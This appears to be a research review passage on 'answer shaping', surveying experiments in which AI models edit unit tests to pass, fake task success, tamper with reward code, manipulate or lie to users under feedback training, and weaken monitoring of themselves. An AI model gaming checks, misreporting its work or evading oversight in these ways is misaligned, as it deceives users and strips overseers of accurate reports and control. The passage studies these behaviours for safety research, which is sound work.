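Researchers can test for answer shaping by lowering the reserve's value under B to 4 and offering the agent two questions. A neutral question gets a truthful answer and carries no penalty, while a leading question always gets the answer "A" and carries a penalty of 1. An agent that scores itself by whatever answer it receives expects 7 from the neutral question and 9 from the leading one. If the reserve's value under B is returned to 10, the neutral question is worth 10 and this agent should switch to it. An agent that cares what the council meant should choose the neutral question in both cases.

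That comparison detects answer shaping but doesn't show that caution caused it, because an expected-value agent that adopts any answer it hears has the same preference. The meaningless coin toss can distinguish the two kinds of agent. If the pool is already under construction and the toss carries a penalty of 1, only a maximin agent with an updated set should choose the toss. If the pool were worth 4 under both interpretations, that agent should decline the toss too.

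The experiment would need many runs. Suppose models fill in the pond in 30% of runs when they follow the maximin instruction and the interpretations agree about the meadow, and in 10% of runs in each of the other three combinations of instruction and meadow. With 200 independent runs of each combination, the extra effect of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Runs of a single scenario tend to resemble each other, so the experimenter would also need many scenarios that aren't about parks.

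*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether ten models know when to check with a user, and its results point to two more problems for the park test. Most of its 156 short scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points, so the park test would have to use several wordings. Good pairs are also hard to write. Of 24 pairs meant to vary only the stakes or the reversibility of an action, 13 also changed something else.

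Experimenters would also have to let the model act, since asking what it would do may give a different result. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action, but ended only 4.2% of tasks with a question when it had to do the work itself. The two settings differed in several ways, and Pochampally doesn't claim to know which caused the drop.

When a written rule determined the correct decision, the three models Pochampally tested applied it almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. A model that receives the park's payoffs and a maximin instruction may therefore just calculate the answer. That would confirm that following the rule can lead it to the incentive, but we would learn little about models whose caution comes from training. Another version of the test should leave out the numbers and tell the model to do only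 what would be acceptable whichever way the council meant its request.

### How often models ask

No published experiment seems to isolate the incentive created by a cautious rule. The closest work on the deference rule measures whether models ask clarifying questions at all, and they usually ask too few. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge whether it is ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when given only the question. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks with similar results, including one in which ten models asked too few clarifying questions and did worse as the conversation went on.

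Newer models may be getting better at asking clarifying questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the average score for this was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%, but the latest models at the time scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. Models that ask more questions don't necessarily influence users less. Anthropic's models supported human agency best overall, but they had the lowest score of any developer for avoiding value manipulation.

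A model that doesn't ask could be avoiding an inconvenient answer, like the agent that expected to hear "cake", or it could just have a habit of responding without asking. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to vary how convenient the expected answer is while keeping it equally informative.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system that could help with this. REVOIR keeps a weighted list of things the user might want and simulates how a user with each intention would reply to a question. It asks only if

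$$V^{\text{ask}}(s,b)>V^{\text{act}}(s,b),$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $b$ is its belief about what the user wants, and both values already include the burden on the user. In household planning tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning.

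REVOIR averages over the user's possible intentions, so it is an expected-value agent. We suggest building cautious versions that differ only in replacing the average with a minimum, taken either before or after the user's answer. If its model of the user is accurate, the original should have no use for a leading question that gets the same reply from everyone, because it would learn nothing from the reply.

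Other researchers have worked out how to set the penalty for asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies separate penalties for interrupting a person, for the time the person spends answering, and for each period that a task remains unfinished. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) distinguishes questions that an agent's working rules require from optional ones. It treats a whole message as optional if any part of it is, so an agent can't disguise an optional question by attaching it to a required one.

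The reward for asking a question matters as well as the penalty. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model with a reward based on how much the user's reply raises the likelihood that a separate, fixed model gives to the known correct answer. A convenient but misleading reply should earn less than an inconvenient, accurate one. The method needs a correct answer in advance, which designers don't have when the dispute is over what somebody meant.

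### Requests for approval

People often approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40.3% of the prompts for actions beyond what an agent was supposed to do under one arrangement and 66.8% under another. The arrangements didn't show people the same actions, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners oversee their assistants, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

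*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action people are approving may not contain the information they need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human overseer is a meaningful safeguard only if they can see what the agent is doing without relying on the agent's own account.

An agent that writes its own requests might therefore be able to get more approvals by leaving things out. But these results are about how people respond, not why an agent writes a request one way or another. To find out why, an experimenter could let the agent choose between a full request and a short one, and vary how much it gains from approval. If the agent chose the short request more often when it gained more from approval, and stopped choosing it when approval didn't affect its score, that would be evidence of answer shaping.

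### Editing the test that disagrees

The closest thing to filling in the pond comes from computer programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks whose written specification contradicts the unit tests, the small automatic checks that a program must pass. For example, the specification might describe a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 isn't prime. A model can pass only by violating the specification. One way is to edit the test, which removes the contradiction.

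GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks in a version based on real software projects, where the tests also contradicted one another. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected result. Making the tests read-only stopped the editing but not the other tricks.

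Zhong and colleagues also told models to stop and flag the problem for a human if they found an error in the task. This reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The result fits the prediction that an agent has less reason to remove a conflict when it can easily hand the conflict to somebody else. But flagging also ended the task immediately, so the models may have stopped because they had a way out of repeated failure.

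*ImpossibleBench* told models to put the specification first, so the goal wasn't really ambiguous. The models also had an obvious reason to edit the tests, since doing so could let them pass. A closer experiment would leave it open whether the specification or the test was wrong, and compare a model told to satisfy both with one told to follow whichever was more likely to be correct. If the model told to satisfy both edited more tests, and stopped when editing no longer made the two agree, caution would be a good explanation for the edits.

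*why do models task game* investigates motives more directly, by changing what a model believes about its situation. It finds that how likely DeepSeek v4 Pro is to fake success depends on what it believes about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. One task was to make a web dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. In one run, the model repeatedly reverted changes that altered the charts, then submitted a version that took 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7% of the original output. It had noted in its written reasoning that the automatic checks wouldn't catch this, and that the instructions didn't explicitly say the output must match.

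The model adopted a more convenient reading of its goal without changing the world or asking anybody. This behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 runs. The investigation also found that a model's written reasoning often contains no plan to mislead even when its final report is misleading, so experimenters can't rely on that reasoning to identify the model's motive.

### Training on people's reactions

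Answer shaping is easier to produce if training rewards the answer itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, behaved well in nearly all situations at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and claiming that failed travel bookings had succeeded.

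In another of their settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience and they tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which changed what users did and therefore how they rated it. Williams and colleagues accept that this setting is unrealistic.

They then ran a therapy-like setting in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in their conversations and behaved properly with almost everyone else. This partly meets the standard of evidence set out above, since the same model manipulates users when this improves its rating and otherwise refrains. But the model was trained to earn good ratings rather than to find out which goal was right, and no cautious rule was involved.

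Efforts to remove the behaviour sometimes changed its form. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged users away from booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often detected no change. A test for answer shaping that offers only one leading question could similarly miss subtler methods.

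The users were all simulated. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people, who had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a computer program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy but made their output harder to judge.

| Task and source of reward | Human error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
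| Passages, reward learned from general chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

A later check casts doubt on what these figures show about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in the set-up. The software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for human judges during training, wasn't given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being right.

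Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general chat preferences, with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned more reward by being wrong. The newer model didn't game the reward even with the shortened passages. They didn't rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human judges. The original judges did make more mistakes, but this is weak evidence that normal RLHF teaches models to mislead. The rerun also suggests that a model may learn to be right if being right is an easy enough way to gain approval, which is another reason to vary how hard it is to get an honest answer in the park test.

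In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models explicitly for persuasion, using records of historical London criminal trials. A model playing the prosecutor had to convince another model, playing a juror, using only the evidence supplied. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far it shifted the juror's belief in a conviction. When the juror started out sceptical, training increased one small model's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six.

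Not all of the invention was deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising false claims, even outside the trial. Such a model may give its overseer a slanted account that it can't itself tell from the truth. Combining advice about acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones worked best, and honest demonstrations also helped. Wei and colleagues rewarded the change of mind directly, so their experiment shows what happens once the incentive exists, not whether a cautious rule would create it.

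*MONA* (2025) suggests a training method that removes delayed benefits. The method rewards an agent for the immediate result of each action plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, but not for what actually happens later. An agent trained this way has no incentive to learn a hidden strategy whose benefits come only after several steps. Experimenters could train one agent with MONA and another in the ordinary way, then check whether only the ordinary one learns to prepare the overseer to give a convenient answer. Both methods could still reward a leading question that pleases the overseer immediately.

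An older experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), tested whether a model would tamper with its own reward. Researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery and then more serious cheating. When it was later given access to a copy of its reward code, it tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without that training never did so in 100,000 trials. Rewriting a reward is different from making different interpretations of it agree. Anthropic also acknowledges that the training was artificial.

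### Being able to change minds

An agent can't shape people's answers unless it can influence them, and several experiments measure that ability. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers explicitly told a model to manipulate people. Depending on the topic, the odds that a participant's belief grew stronger were 1.04 to 4.76 times those in a comparison group without AI. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters.

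Slow, hidden influence may be much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. This is mildly reassuring about an agent that asks its overseer a long series of slightly slanted questions, although people may hold political views more firmly than views about what they meant by an instruction. In all of these experiments, the researchers decided that the AI should persuade, so we can learn from the results how much an agent could gain by influencing its overseer, but not whether caution would lead it to try.

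Reported incidents don't establish the motive either. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour. Weakening a monitor changes what overseers can see, but it doesn't necessarily change what they would tell the agent to do. Nobody has shown that these agents would have left the monitoring alone if their instructions had been unambiguous.
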